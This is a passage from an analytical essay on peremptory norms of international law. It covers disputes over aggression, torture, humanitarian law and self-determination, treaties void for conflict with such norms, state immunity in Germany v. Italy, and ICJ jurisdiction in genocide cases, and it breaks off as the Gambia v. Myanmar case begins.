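States disagree sharply about these limits. Article 51 of the Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments allow force only once an attack has begun. Others would let a state strike first when an attack is imminent, for example when a neighbour is fuelling missiles aimed at its cities. Israel and the United States have gone further. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq, arguing that it could not wait until Iraq had a bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the United States nevertheless claimed a right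 to act against threats even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. A UN panel of experts in 2004 accepted force against imminent attacks but rejected unilateral force against more distant threats. A government can hold any of these views and still sincerely accept a peremptory ban on aggression, because it will believe the ban never covered the kind of self-defence it favours.

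The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, uses a narrower definition. Its members agreed on it in 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, and added it to the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. According to crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression*, only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime. The state's act must also be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". An understanding adopted at the same conference adds that none of these three is enough alone. A brief border raid could therefore count as aggression under the 1974 text without being a crime under the Rome Statute.

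"Character" is the vaguest of the three. Lawyers commonly take it to exclude operations whose illegality is open to serious argument, and humanitarian intervention is the usual example. At Kampala the United States asked for an understanding that force used to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity would not be aggression. It didn't get one, so a leader who ordered such an intervention would have to argue that any violation was not "manifest".

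Even this narrow definition has won limited acceptance. In *Lessons learnt from the Kampala amendments, ratification procedures and their implementation* (2025), six campaign groups counted 49 ratifications when the court had 125 members. The ICC Assembly of States Parties (2025) postponed until 2029 a decision on widening the court's jurisdiction over aggression. According to the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression's *Outcome of the Special Session* (2025), France, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Japan were among those blocking the change. None of these governments defends aggression, so their reluctance suggests that agreement on a rule also depends on who will apply it and to whom.

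### Torture

Under the standard definition, from the UN Convention against Torture (1984), torture means intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering for a purpose such as getting information, punishing or intimidating. The act counts as torture only if a public official inflicts the pain, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. The treaty allows no exception for war or public emergency.

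The Convention also requires states to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" that falls short of torture, but of the two, the Commission's list of peremptory norms mentions only torture. A government that wants to use a brutal method without appearing to breach a peremptory norm therefore has a reason to argue that the pain it causes is not "severe".

People can honestly disagree about what counts as torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights considered five methods that British forces had used on detainees in Northern Ireland: hooding, loud noise, prolonged standing against a wall, and depriving them of sleep and of food and drink. The court held that the methods together were inhuman and degrading but were not torture. An investigating commission had earlier found unanimously that they were torture. In 1999 the court said it might in future classify as torture some acts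 it had previously treated only as inhuman.

The United States took the narrowing much further after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 1 August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, sent the White House a memorandum on interrogation, signed by Jay Bybee and drafted mainly by John Yoo. They argued that, under the American statute that carries out the Convention, physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and mental harm only if it lasted for months or years. They also argued that the interrogator must have specifically intended to cause severe pain, and that knowing it would probably result was not enough.

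The lawyers borrowed the wording about organ failure from laws on emergency medical benefits, which have nothing to do with torture. They also cited the European judgment of 1978. A second memorandum of the same date approved ten methods for use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

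Most of this left the ban formally intact. But the first memorandum also included a fallback argument that applying the statute to interrogations ordered by the president in wartime might be unconstitutional. That comes close to claiming a right to torture, and it suggests that its drafters did not fully trust their own definition.

The press obtained the first memorandum in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. A replacement published in December rejected the organ-failure standard, but the office said in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. In 2006 the UN committee that monitors the Convention told the United States to give up waterboarding and other abusive methods. In January 2009 President Obama barred officials from relying on the old advice.

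The episode is good evidence that the prohibition had some force, since a government that felt free to torture would not have needed such a strained definition. It also shows how little that force can protect a prisoner. Although the memoranda did not change international law, interrogators relied on them, and the narrow reading was effective as long as only the government's own lawyers applied it.

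### The basic rules of humanitarian law

No government claims a right to massacre civilians or kill prisoners of war. But the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms includes "the basic rules of international humanitarian law" without defining "basic". A 2006 report by the Commission's study group equated the basic rules with a single prohibition, on hostilities directed at the civilian population. Others would include the rules in Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which forbid murder, torture and hostage-taking even in civil wars.

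States disagree about the limits of the ban on attacking civilians. When the United Kingdom joined an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it reserved the option of retaliating against an enemy that made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians. States also disagree about how much unintended harm to civilians an attack may cause for a given military advantage.

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion the court named two "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law. Armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The court called the fundamental rules "intransgressible", a term Tladi admits he still does not understand. The court declined to decide whether the rules were peremptory, saying that the Assembly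 had asked about the legality of the weapons, not the rank of the rules.

The court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of war, but left open the extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opponents voted no because they thought using the weapons was always unlawful.

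Nuclear states had argued that a small weapon could hit a purely military target, and part of the court's difficulty was that the judges did not think they had enough information to rule out every such use. They also noted that the states defending limited use had not shown that it was feasible or would not escalate. Swazo and Islam (2024), in *The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide*, accept that a low-yield weapon used on an army in a desert, or on warships far from civilians, might not be an indiscriminate attack.

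The other part was political, because a number of states had based their security on nuclear deterrence for decades, and the court was unwilling to disregard either that practice or a state's right to survive. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with basic rules that allow no exceptions. If a weapon cannot be used in a way that distinguishes between soldiers and civilians, the attacker's desperation does not change that. If it can, using it may be lawful in less extreme cases too. The court avoided choosing between these answers, and no later ruling has settled the question.

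Swazo and Islam count nine nuclear-armed states and argue that the rest of the world is a large enough majority to bind them to a peremptory prohibition on using nuclear weapons. However, a state can lack nuclear weapons without accepting that nobody may use them. Most members of NATO have none but rely on American ones, as do Japan and South Korea. A treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but fewer than half of the UN's members have ratified it.

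### Self-determination

Governments agree that self-determination at least gives a colonised people the right to choose independence. They disagree about whether it gives a minority in an existing country any right to secede, and about how much say it guarantees a people in its own government. In 2001, for example, India accepted that the right is peremptory but excluded secession from it.

The ICJ avoided calling the right to self-determination peremptory for decades, describing it instead as "essential" or as the source of a duty *erga omnes*. The court first did so in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, which found Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. The opinion stated that self-determination is a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". It did not explain why it limited the statement to such cases or cite evidence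 that states accept the right as peremptory.

Judges who supported the finding interpreted it differently. Cleveland, in *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* (2024), calls self-determination a "broad and indeterminate right" whose peremptory status is clearest for foreign domination. Because even a lawful occupation temporarily denies a people some self-government, she reads the court as meaning a prolonged occupation in which the occupier seeks permanent control and suppresses the right for decades. Tladi finds the wording "rather unclear" and thinks it leaves open the status of the right's other elements. Judge Xue Hanqin held that the status of the Palestinian right rests on general law, not on the special circumstances of this occupation.

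*Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded* (Arcari 2024) suggests that the court was answering some governments' claim that the Palestinian right to self-determination was relative, so that it had to be balanced against Israel's security and left to negotiation. The court replied that an occupying power cannot place conditions on the right's existence. On Arcari's reading, the remark about peremptory status supported that reply and was not meant to settle the status of self-determination everywhere.

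He worries that the limit produces a peremptory norm "à la carte". His example is a people living under its own government's apartheid. A 1970 General Assembly declaration implies that the right applies to them, but no foreign power occupies their country, so the limit might let their government impose conditions on the right. The example is less troubling than it looks, because apartheid breaches a separate peremptory norm. The problem would be harder for a people whose government denies it self-rule without practising racial discrimination.

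The evidence that states accept the right as peremptory is fairly strong. By Tladi's count, statements on behalf of more than 100 states supported this status in the 2024 proceedings. Of the 86 states that commented on the Commission's conclusions in 2022, only Israel, the United States, Estonia, the United Kingdom and Morocco questioned it. Arcari replies that these five represent an important sector of the international community, so the majority may not be representative. But they do not make up most of any region or legal tradition, and the Commission's test gives no extra weight to powerful states. A better objection is that many supporters may have had only colonial rule and foreign occupation in mind, in which case their statements would not show that they accept the whole right as peremptory.

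The General Assembly endorsed the finding in September 2024 but kept the limit, calling the right peremptory "in such a situation of foreign occupation". The ICJ could have clarified the matter in its October 2025 opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations, but it gave self-determination six short paragraphs and left it out of its formal conclusions. Byam Shaw (2026), in *The Elephant in the Courtroom*, reports that Judges Brant, Tladi and Xue regretted this, but notes that the 2024 finding remains unchallenged. Abbas (2026), in *Self-Determination and Judicial Silence*, adds that the ICJ and the European Union's highest court have left important questions under-explained, including what other states must do, when a court may presume that a people has consented, and how to protect a people whose land becomes uninhabitable.

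### The price of agreement

A prohibition that rival states will accept is likely to be either narrow or vague. A ban on annexing a neighbour by force would win nearly universal support, but it would not cover blockades, air strikes or proxy wars. A ban on all unlawful force would cover them, and rival governments might sign it just as readily, since each could still decide for itself which force was lawful.

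Critics have objected to the vagueness of peremptory norms since the Vienna conference, where France complained that governments held divergent and even conflicting views of what the norms contained. These critics argue that a rule every government interprets for itself restrains nobody, because each government finds that the rule permits its own conduct and forbids its enemy's, and no neutral reader can prove it wrong. Arcari makes the related point that a norm whose rank depends on the facts of each case undermines legal certainty, because it gives states little warning of what it requires.

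The argument for vague wording is that without it there would often be no common rule. A government that could never accept its rival's definition may accept words that both can use. The two sides then argue about what the words cover, and a court or a later conference can make them more precise. The history of the 1974 definition partly supports this argument. Cold War rivals approved the text although neither side fully liked it. The Security Council, for which it was written, has rarely if ever used it as intended, but the ICJ applied one clause in 1986, and the Kampala conference later copied its whole list of acts.

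But the ICJ applied the clause on armed bands, which the negotiators had argued over and narrowed. That bargaining contributed as much to the clause's value as any vagueness did. The torture definition shows the risk of relying on precision alone. Its drafters specified the purpose, the intent and the official's role, but American lawyers still got around it by interpreting the word "severe" narrowly.

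A rule can arguably survive vague limits if its central cases are clear and someone other than the accused government can interpret the rest. The ban on annexation by force has clear central cases, because people can see that a state has taken its neighbour's land without settling the limits of anticipatory self-defence. The phrase "basic rules" is less clear, because readers have to decide which rules it covers before they can apply any of them.

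Unclear limits are also more dangerous for some rules than for others. States can usually tolerate disagreement about whether a minor naval clash is aggression. But the case the ICJ left open in 1996 involves a nuclear-armed state that believes it is about to be destroyed, and a wrong answer could kill millions.

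## What the status does to conflicting rules

When a peremptory norm clearly forbids some conduct, its status is supposed to defeat any other rule that allows or requires that conduct. In *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, Tladi (2018) says a treaty conflicts with such a norm if it contracts out of the norm, or permits or requires what the norm forbids.

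Under conclusion 20, anyone who suspects a conflict with a peremptory norm should first look for a reading of the other rule that avoids it. In 2016, for example, the European Union's highest court had to decide whether a trade agreement with Morocco covered Western Sahara, which Morocco claims and mostly controls. The court held that it did not, because the territory's people have a right to self-determination. The agreement stayed in force, but over a smaller area. The International Law Commission (2022) cites the case in its commentary and warns against readings that ordinary methods of interpretation would not support. If no compatible reading exists, the conflicting rule has no legal force.

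### What falls and what the parties must undo

Suppose that the slave-trade treaty described earlier also has a clause dividing a fishing ground. If the two states sign it today, the whole treaty is void from the start, including the fishing clause. The Commission reasoned, when it drafted this rule in 1966, that the parties could always sign a new treaty without the offending part.

The parties to a void treaty may already have acted on it. Conclusion 12 requires them to eliminate the consequences "as far as possible" and to bring their relations into line with the norm. The duty to eliminate consequences covers only acts that relied on the offending provisions, and the Commission treats it as a duty to make best efforts. The two states would have to free the captives they could still find, but they would not have to pay each other back for the fish.

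Suppose instead that they signed the treaty in 1750, before the prohibition of slavery became peremptory. The treaty was valid then and becomes void only when the norm emerges, after which neither state has to perform it. The fishing clause can survive if it works without the rest, if the slave clauses were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and if continuing to perform it would not be unjust. The parties also keep rights they acquired earlier, unless keeping them would breach the new norm, so a state could keep its old fishing revenue but not the people it still held as slaves.

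The other kinds of rule lose only the part that conflicts:

- **Reservations.** A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty but excludes or alters a term for itself. If the term repeats a peremptory norm, the norm still binds the state. A reservation that looks harmless can also fail because of how it would apply. The right to education is not peremptory, but a state could not use a reservation to deny that right to one racial group.
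- **Custom.** Just as a conflicting new custom never forms, an older custom ceases to exist to the extent that it conflicts with a new norm.
- **One-sided promises.** A government can bind itself by a public declaration. If it promises to send troops to help an ally conquer a neighbour, it has no legal duty to send them.

### Can the Security Council order a breach?

Under the Commission's conclusion 16, a Security Council resolution creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. UN members must otherwise carry out the Council's binding decisions, and Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties. But Article 103 can't give priority to an obligation that doesn't exist. The Commission's position is logical, because the Council gets its powers from a treaty, and states cannot use a treaty to confer a power to set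 peremptory norms aside.

Several governments were uneasy about saying that peremptory norms limit the Security Council's powers. The United Kingdom told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2018 that no state practice supports refusing to comply with a binding resolution because it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Russia warned that the conclusion could undermine the Council's work, and the United States had cautioned against general pronouncements in 2005. All three have a veto on the Council. The Nordic countries, by contrast, reported in 2005 a "widely held view" that peremptory norms do limit the Council's powers.

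The Commission considers it highly unlikely that a resolution would conflict with a peremptory norm on its face. The harder case is a resolution whose effects become unacceptable. In 1991 the Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia. Two years later, in Bosnia's genocide case before the ICJ, Judge Elihu Lauterpacht suggested that the embargo might have made UN members unwilling supporters of genocide, because it kept the Bosnian government from arming itself against better-equipped Serb forces. If so, he thought, the embargo might have ceased to bind them. The ICJ did not rule on the point, and the Council began to lift the embargo only after the November 1995 peace deal.

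National and regional courts have considered the question in sanctions cases. In 2007 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court held that peremptory norms limit the duty to apply Council resolutions, but it found no breach in the sanctions on Youssef Nada, a businessman the Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism. A European Union court took the same approach to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2005, and he lost as well. He won on appeal in 2008, when the EU's highest court annulled the measures against him for violating fundamental rights in EU law, without addressing peremptory norms.

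### The notice procedure

To stop states from simply declaring inconvenient treaties void, as Western governments at Vienna feared they would, the Commission recommends a procedure in conclusion 21, modelled on the one in the Vienna Convention:

1. The state notifies the other states concerned in writing of its claim and of what it proposes to do.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead.
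3. If a state objects, they look for a solution by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means.
4. If they find none within twelve months, and the objecting state offers to take the matter to the ICJ or another body that can bind them both, the first state should wait for the ruling. If the objector makes no such offer, the procedure no longer holds the first state back.

A state that meets an objection at the end of the third month could wait fifteen months before acting, and much longer if the case goes to court. That is a long delay if the treaty authorises an invasion. The procedure is also only a recommendation, because the Commission could not impose treaty procedures on states that had not accepted them. The Vienna Convention's version binds its parties, but some have made reservations to the part about the ICJ.

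### Attempts to have a treaty declared void

Governments have seldom claimed that a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm. Cyprus did so before the Security Council in 1964. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom each reserved a right to act to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey read this as a right to intervene by force, and Cyprus argued that the treaty would violate a peremptory norm if it meant that. The Council did not declare the treaty void. Turkey relied on the same clause when it invaded in 1974.

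In the Camp David accords of 1978, Egypt and Israel agreed on a framework for peace and for Palestinian self-government. Some Arab states argued that the accords violated the Palestinians' right to self-determination. In 1979 the General Assembly declared that the accords had no validity in so far as they purported to decide the future of the Palestinians. The Assembly did not mention peremptory norms, but Tladi counts the episode as relevant practice because the Assembly relied on a right that has peremptory status. Egypt and Israel had already signed their peace treaty by then, and it remains in force.

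The American claim was more tentative. On 29 December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the State Department's legal adviser wrote a memorandum on the Soviet-Afghan friendship treaty. He argued that if the treaty did support that kind of intervention, it would be void because it conflicted with the UN Charter's ban on force. Soviet troops stayed for nine years and left because of the war's military and political toll. As de Wet observes, none of these three claims affected the validity of the treaty concerned.

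Later cases have come a little closer. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia signed a treaty to share the oil and gas under the sea south of East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia. Australia accepted that its treaty would be void if self-determination was peremptory and the treaty conflicted with it. In 1995 the ICJ held that it could not judge Indonesia's conduct in Indonesia's absence, so it did not decide whether the treaty was void.

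In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an eighteenth-century agreement between the Dutch and the Saramaka, a people descended from escaped slaves. The Saramaka had promised to capture and return other escaped slaves. The court held that, if this was a treaty, a later peremptory norm had made it void. An American military tribunal had reasoned similarly in 1948, when lawyers for managers of the Krupp arms firm relied on a supposed agreement with Vichy France to use French prisoners of war as labour. The tribunal found no proof that the agreement existed and added that it would have been void anyway. These are two of the clearest judicial statements that a treaty can be void for its content, but neither court had to release a government from a treaty still in operation.

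The nearest thing to a modern success came in October 2024, when the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of EU decisions approving two newer agreements with Morocco, on farm products and fishing, because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to them. The court relied on self-determination and on the rule that a treaty cannot bind outsiders without their consent, so it did not need Article 53.

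### Germany v. Italy and state immunity

The most important test concerned state immunity, a customary rule that bars one country's courts from hearing claims against another state over its sovereign acts, such as the conduct of its army. In August 1944 German forces captured an Italian civilian, Luigi Ferrini, and deported him to Germany to do forced labour in the arms industry. He sued Germany in Italy in 1998. In 2004 Italy's highest ordinary court allowed the claim, reasoning that deportation and forced labour of this kind were international crimes and that the norms against them outranked immunity.

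Other victims brought claims too, and Germany, which did not deny the crimes, took Italy to the International Court of Justice. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the court held by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It surveyed national laws and judgments and found that customary international law still protected a state from such claims, however serious the acts of its armed forces.

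The ICJ then rejected the argument about rank because it found no conflict between the rules. The norms against Germany's wartime conduct are substantive rules about what a state may do, while immunity is a procedural rule that determines only whether a particular court may hear the claim. An Italian judge who dismissed Ferrini's claim would not be declaring his deportation lawful or releasing Germany from any duty to compensate him. The ICJ also doubted that a duty to compensate every individual victim could be peremptory, given a century of peace settlements in which states had waived reparations or accepted lump sums.

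There was also the practical argument that a court has to decide on immunity before it hears the evidence. If serious wrongs removed immunity, a claimant could defeat it by wording the claim skilfully.

The ICJ's distinction is troubling because a procedural rule can defeat a prohibition in practice without contradicting it. Germany's compensation scheme excluded captured Italian soldiers on the ground that they had been prisoners of war, although Germany had denied them that status during the war. The ICJ itself found this a matter of "surprise — and regret". If the wrongdoer refuses to pay and no foreign court may hear the claim, the duty to compensate may be worth nothing to the victim. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf argued in dissent that immunity should give way in exceptional cases where victims have no other remedy. The distinction would also seem to protect a treaty in which two governments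 promised never to let their courts hear torture claims against each other. Such a treaty would not permit torture, but it would obviously be meant to shield both governments from liability for it.

This is a strong objection to the result but a weaker one to the ICJ's reading of the law. Article 53 stops states from agreeing to set a prohibition aside, but it does not guarantee that a court will hear every victim's claim. A broad exception to immunity would also let any country's judges rule on any other country's wars. The European Court of Human Rights had faced a similar choice in 2001, when a man who had sued Kuwait in Britain for torture challenged its immunity, and it upheld that immunity by one vote.

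In 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court allowed the claims to proceed again in Italian courts. It accepted that the ICJ had stated international law correctly, but held that the immunity rule could not enter Italian law where it violated the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and access to a court. It therefore struck down legislation that gave effect to the ICJ's judgment. The claimants could sue because an entrenched national constitution blocked the immunity rule, which the peremptory norms had not overridden.

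Germany sued Italy again in April 2022, having counted more than 25 new claims since the ICJ's judgment, according to Dawn's *Germany takes Italy to UN court again over Nazi compensation claims* (2022). The Italian government quickly issued a decree that created a fund for victims and stopped them from enforcing judgments against German property. Germany then withdrew its request for urgent measures, and Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 2023. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with love* discusses whether that ruling should lead Germany to drop the case. In December 2024, the ICJ suspended the proceedings at Germany's request, pending Italian cases that could make the proceedings unnecessary (International Court of Justice, 2024).

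Italian courts are still ruling against Germany. Rhein-Zeitung's *SS-Massaker in Italien* (2026) reported on 29 November that a court had awarded compensation over a massacre of several hundred civilians in Tuscany in August 1944. According to Вести.Ру's *Италия взыскала с Германии миллион евро за расправу над итальянцем*, the award was 1.18 million euros plus interest, and the claimant is a 79-year-old man whose father lost four relatives in the massacre, at Sant'Anna di Stazzema. Under the 2022 decree, the money should come from the Italian fund. This compromise lets victims win judgments and Germany keep its property, but Italian taxpayers pay for German crimes.

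A few other courts have also refused immunity to foreign states, including Brazil's Supreme Court in 2021 and courts in South Korea in 2021 and 2023, but most have not. Claimants and prosecutors have had more success against individual officials. In 1999 Britain's highest court denied Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, immunity from extradition for torture, though most of the judges relied on the Convention against Torture, not on the norm's rank. *Immunities of State officials* (Ravinska 2026) reports that a Polish court ruled in June 2026 that immunity should not hinder an investigation of alleged international crimes by Israeli officials. The International Law Commission left this question out of its conclusions, treating it as a matter for the particular norms that prohibit crimes.

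### Does the rank change anything?

De Wet argues that peremptory status has had little legal effect. The ICJ recognised the bans on genocide and torture as peremptory, but this did not decide either case. The Inter-American Court has called many norms peremptory, but the duties it derived from them, such as prosecuting those responsible for widespread abuses, already existed under the treaties it applies. The International Criminal Court cited the peremptory status of certain norms to set aside conflicting national law, but ordinary treaty law also prevents a state from using its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

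She blames the content of the norms, which she finds either very narrow or very vague, and concludes that the concept is "too rudimentary" to entrench human rights values. She also worries that ranking a few norms above the rest may make ordinary rights seem less important. But she grants that calling a norm peremptory strengthens its moral appeal and makes it harder to argue against.

De Wet's account of the court cases is convincing, and the Italian litigation supports it. Her account also helps explain a disagreement that Tladi described to the Commission. Tladi remarked in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions of Peremptory Norms* that some people thought *jus cogens* "could perform magic beyond the dreamer's wildest dreams", while others saw no difference between its consequences and those of other rules. In the cases de Wet examines, the second group is mostly right.

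But court cases may be a poor measure of whether a rule against certain agreements works, because the rule could stop governments from making such agreements, leaving judges little to strike down. The International Law Commission takes this view, saying that void treaties are rare because states do not generally conclude treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. Similarly, the shortage of lawsuits over murder contracts does not show that the law on such contracts is useless.

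Treaties that conflict with peremptory norms would be rare even if the rule voiding them had no effect, because governments rarely need a treaty to commit atrocities and can arrange foreign help informally. In November 1975 intelligence officials from five South American governments, most of them dictatorships, met in Santiago and agreed to cooperate against "subversion". In what became Operation Condor, their agents kidnapped, tortured and killed exiles across the continent. Their written agreement concerned the exchange of information, and they needed no court to enforce the rest. Whether an agreement is void matters only if someone wants to rely on it as law, for instance to justify an invasion or to hold a reluctant partner to its promise.

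History weakly supports the Commission's view. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia, and in 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe. Known treaties of this kind have been rare since 1945. But the UN Charter's ban on the use of force that year, nuclear weapons and the end of the European empires may also explain the decline, much of which came before Article 53 existed.

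Government archives could provide better evidence. Drafts and legal advice might show that officials dropped a clause because it would be void, or that ministers abandoned a treaty for that reason. Researchers could also check whether states avoid agreements that breach peremptory norms more than agreements that breach ordinary human rights law. If they avoid both equally, the higher rank probably adds little. In the 1979 memorandum, a government lawyer applied the test to a real treaty, but it was a rival's treaty. Australia applied the test to its own treaty in the East Timor case, three years after signing it. The most useful evidence would be a record of a lawyer applying the test to a government's own draft and persuading the government not to sign.

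## How a breach reaches a court

When a government tortures or kills without a treaty authorising it, judges have no treaty to strike down. Another state may still ask the ICJ to rule that the government has broken the law and must repair the harm. The suing state, or applicant, must show that the accused state consented to the court's jurisdiction, that the applicant has standing (a right to complain of the breach), and that the breach happened. Many claims fail on jurisdiction, before the judges consider the evidence.

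### Consent, even for genocide

States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in several ways. Two governments can agree to send it an existing dispute. A government can also accept jurisdiction in advance by making a standing declaration, which covers disputes with other states that have made one. Roughly 75 of the UN's 193 members have done so, often with exceptions. Some treaties contain a clause that lets any party sue another over a breach. Article IX of the Genocide Convention (1948) is such a clause, but more than a dozen states, including China, India and the United States, opted out of it by reservation when they joined.

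The Democratic Republic of the Congo tested whether peremptory rank could overcome a reservation of this kind. In 2002 it sued Rwanda over massacres and other abuses in eastern Congo, relying on Article IX among other treaty clauses. Rwanda had excluded Article IX, but Congo argued that the exclusion was void because the prohibition of genocide is peremptory. In 2006 the ICJ agreed, for the first time in a judgment, that the prohibition is peremptory, but it dismissed the case by 15 votes to 2. The court reasoned that Rwanda still had a duty not to commit genocide and that its reservation excluded only one way of settling disputes about that duty. It added that no peremptory norm requires a state to accept the court's jurisdiction.

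Five judges agreed with the result but expressed serious concern that states could still choose whether to let the court judge claims of genocide against them. Rwanda withdrew its reservation in 2008, too late to help Congo's case. In 2025, Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide by arming a militia in Darfur. The Emirates had also excluded Article IX, so the ICJ removed the case from its list within about two months.

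Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, the West's part of the bargain over peremptory norms, provides a route to court only for disputes about whether such a norm has made a treaty void. A dispute about a massacre doesn't qualify unless it raises that question. The Convention also applies only to treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, which was one reason Article 66 did not help Congo.

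Reservations weaken Article 66 further. China and the Soviet Union rejected it when they joined the Convention, and Russia inherited the Soviet position. Some Western governments, including the Netherlands, replied that the linked rules on void treaties would not apply between themselves and states that had opted out of Article 66. France and India never joined the Convention, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. No applicant has yet used Article 66 to obtain an ICJ ruling that a treaty is void.

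An applicant therefore usually needs a treaty about the particular prohibition. The norms on the International Law Commission's list differ widely in this respect:

| Peremptory norm | Treaty clause that lets one party sue another at the ICJ |
|---|---|
| Genocide | Genocide Convention (1948), Article IX |
| Slavery | Supplementary slavery convention (1956), Article 10 |
| Racial discrimination and apartheid | Convention on racial discrimination (1965), Article 22 |
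| Torture | Convention against Torture (1984), Article 30 |
| Aggression | None |
| Crimes against humanity | None; no general treaty is in force |
| Basic rules of humanitarian law | None in the Geneva Conventions |
| Self-determination | None |

Some of these clauses have preconditions. A state that wants to sue over torture, for example, must first try negotiation and arbitration.

### How a distant state gained the right to complain

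Under the ordinary rules, a state can sue only over a wrong done to itself or its nationals. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, Belgium sued Spain over the ruin of an electricity company whose shareholders were mostly Belgian. The company was registered in Canada, so in 1970 the ICJ held that Belgium could not bring the claim. The court contrasted the duties in that case with obligations *erga omnes*, in which all states have a legal interest. Its examples were the duties that follow from the bans on aggression and genocide and from basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

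The remark did not help Belgium, and it came four years after the court had rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's case over apartheid because they lacked a legal interest. But it gave later applicants an argument for standing. Who may complain of a breach depends on whether the obligation is *erga omnes*. Peremptory status settles a different question, whether states can set the rule aside. The International Law Commission holds that every peremptory norm creates obligations *erga omnes*, though some obligations *erga omnes*, such as the duty to protect the climate, might not be peremptory.

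A state's right to complain about a breach does not give a court jurisdiction to hear the complaint. In the 1995 East Timor case, the ICJ accepted that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states, but it called that status and consent to jurisdiction "two different things".

Belgium had both consent and standing in its case against Senegal over Hissène Habré. Both states had joined the Convention against Torture, which has a clause consenting to the ICJ's jurisdiction. Belgium said that some of Habré's accusers were Belgian nationals, but the court did not need to decide whether that mattered. It held in 2012 that all parties to the Convention have a common interest in preventing torture and in denying torturers a refuge, so any party could demand that another comply. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, meaning that a state owes them to every other party to the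 treaty. The court ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him.

The Habré ruling matters because the victims' own government often committed the abuses, and there may be no other state that counts as injured. Canada and the Netherlands used the same approach in 2023 to sue Syria over the torture of its own people.

### Proving an intent to destroy

Once the applicant in a genocide case has established jurisdiction and standing, it has to prove intent. Under the Genocide Convention, genocide means committing any of five acts with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births within the group, and forcibly transferring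 its children to another group. An army that terrorises a people into leaving a province so that it can take the land commits grave crimes, but it commits genocide only if it also intends to destroy the group.

Governments seldom write down an intent to commit genocide, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers did. Bosnia sued Yugoslavia in 1993, and the ICJ decided the case in 2007, when the respondent was Serbia. The court held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if the conduct could point to nothing else. In 2015, in Croatia's case against Serbia, it restated the test as whether genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from the conduct.

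Bosnia's claim mostly failed. The ICJ accepted that Bosnian Serb forces had killed, raped and detained Muslims in many parts of the country, but it found genocidal intent only at Srebrenica, where those forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. It held that Serbia had not committed that genocide, because the Bosnian Serb army was not part of the Serbian state and Bosnia had not shown that Serbia directed the massacre.

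Serbia was still responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, because it had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did nothing to stop them. It had also failed to help bring General Ratko Mladić to trial. The ICJ awarded no money, since Bosnia had not proved that Serbian pressure would have averted the killings. In the Croatian case, the court dismissed both Croatia's claim and Serbia's counterclaim because it found no genocidal intent.

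Article IX gives the ICJ jurisdiction over genocide but not over crimes against humanity or war crimes. Under the strict test, if an applicant proves mass murder and expulsion but not an intent to destroy, the court has to dismiss the main claim. A state that wants a ruling on other atrocities therefore has a strong incentive to call them genocide.

### The Gambia sues Myanmar

In August 2017 an armed group attacked police and army posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State. The army responded with what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes a campaign of massacres, rape and arson that forced more than 700,000 people to flee to Bangladesh.

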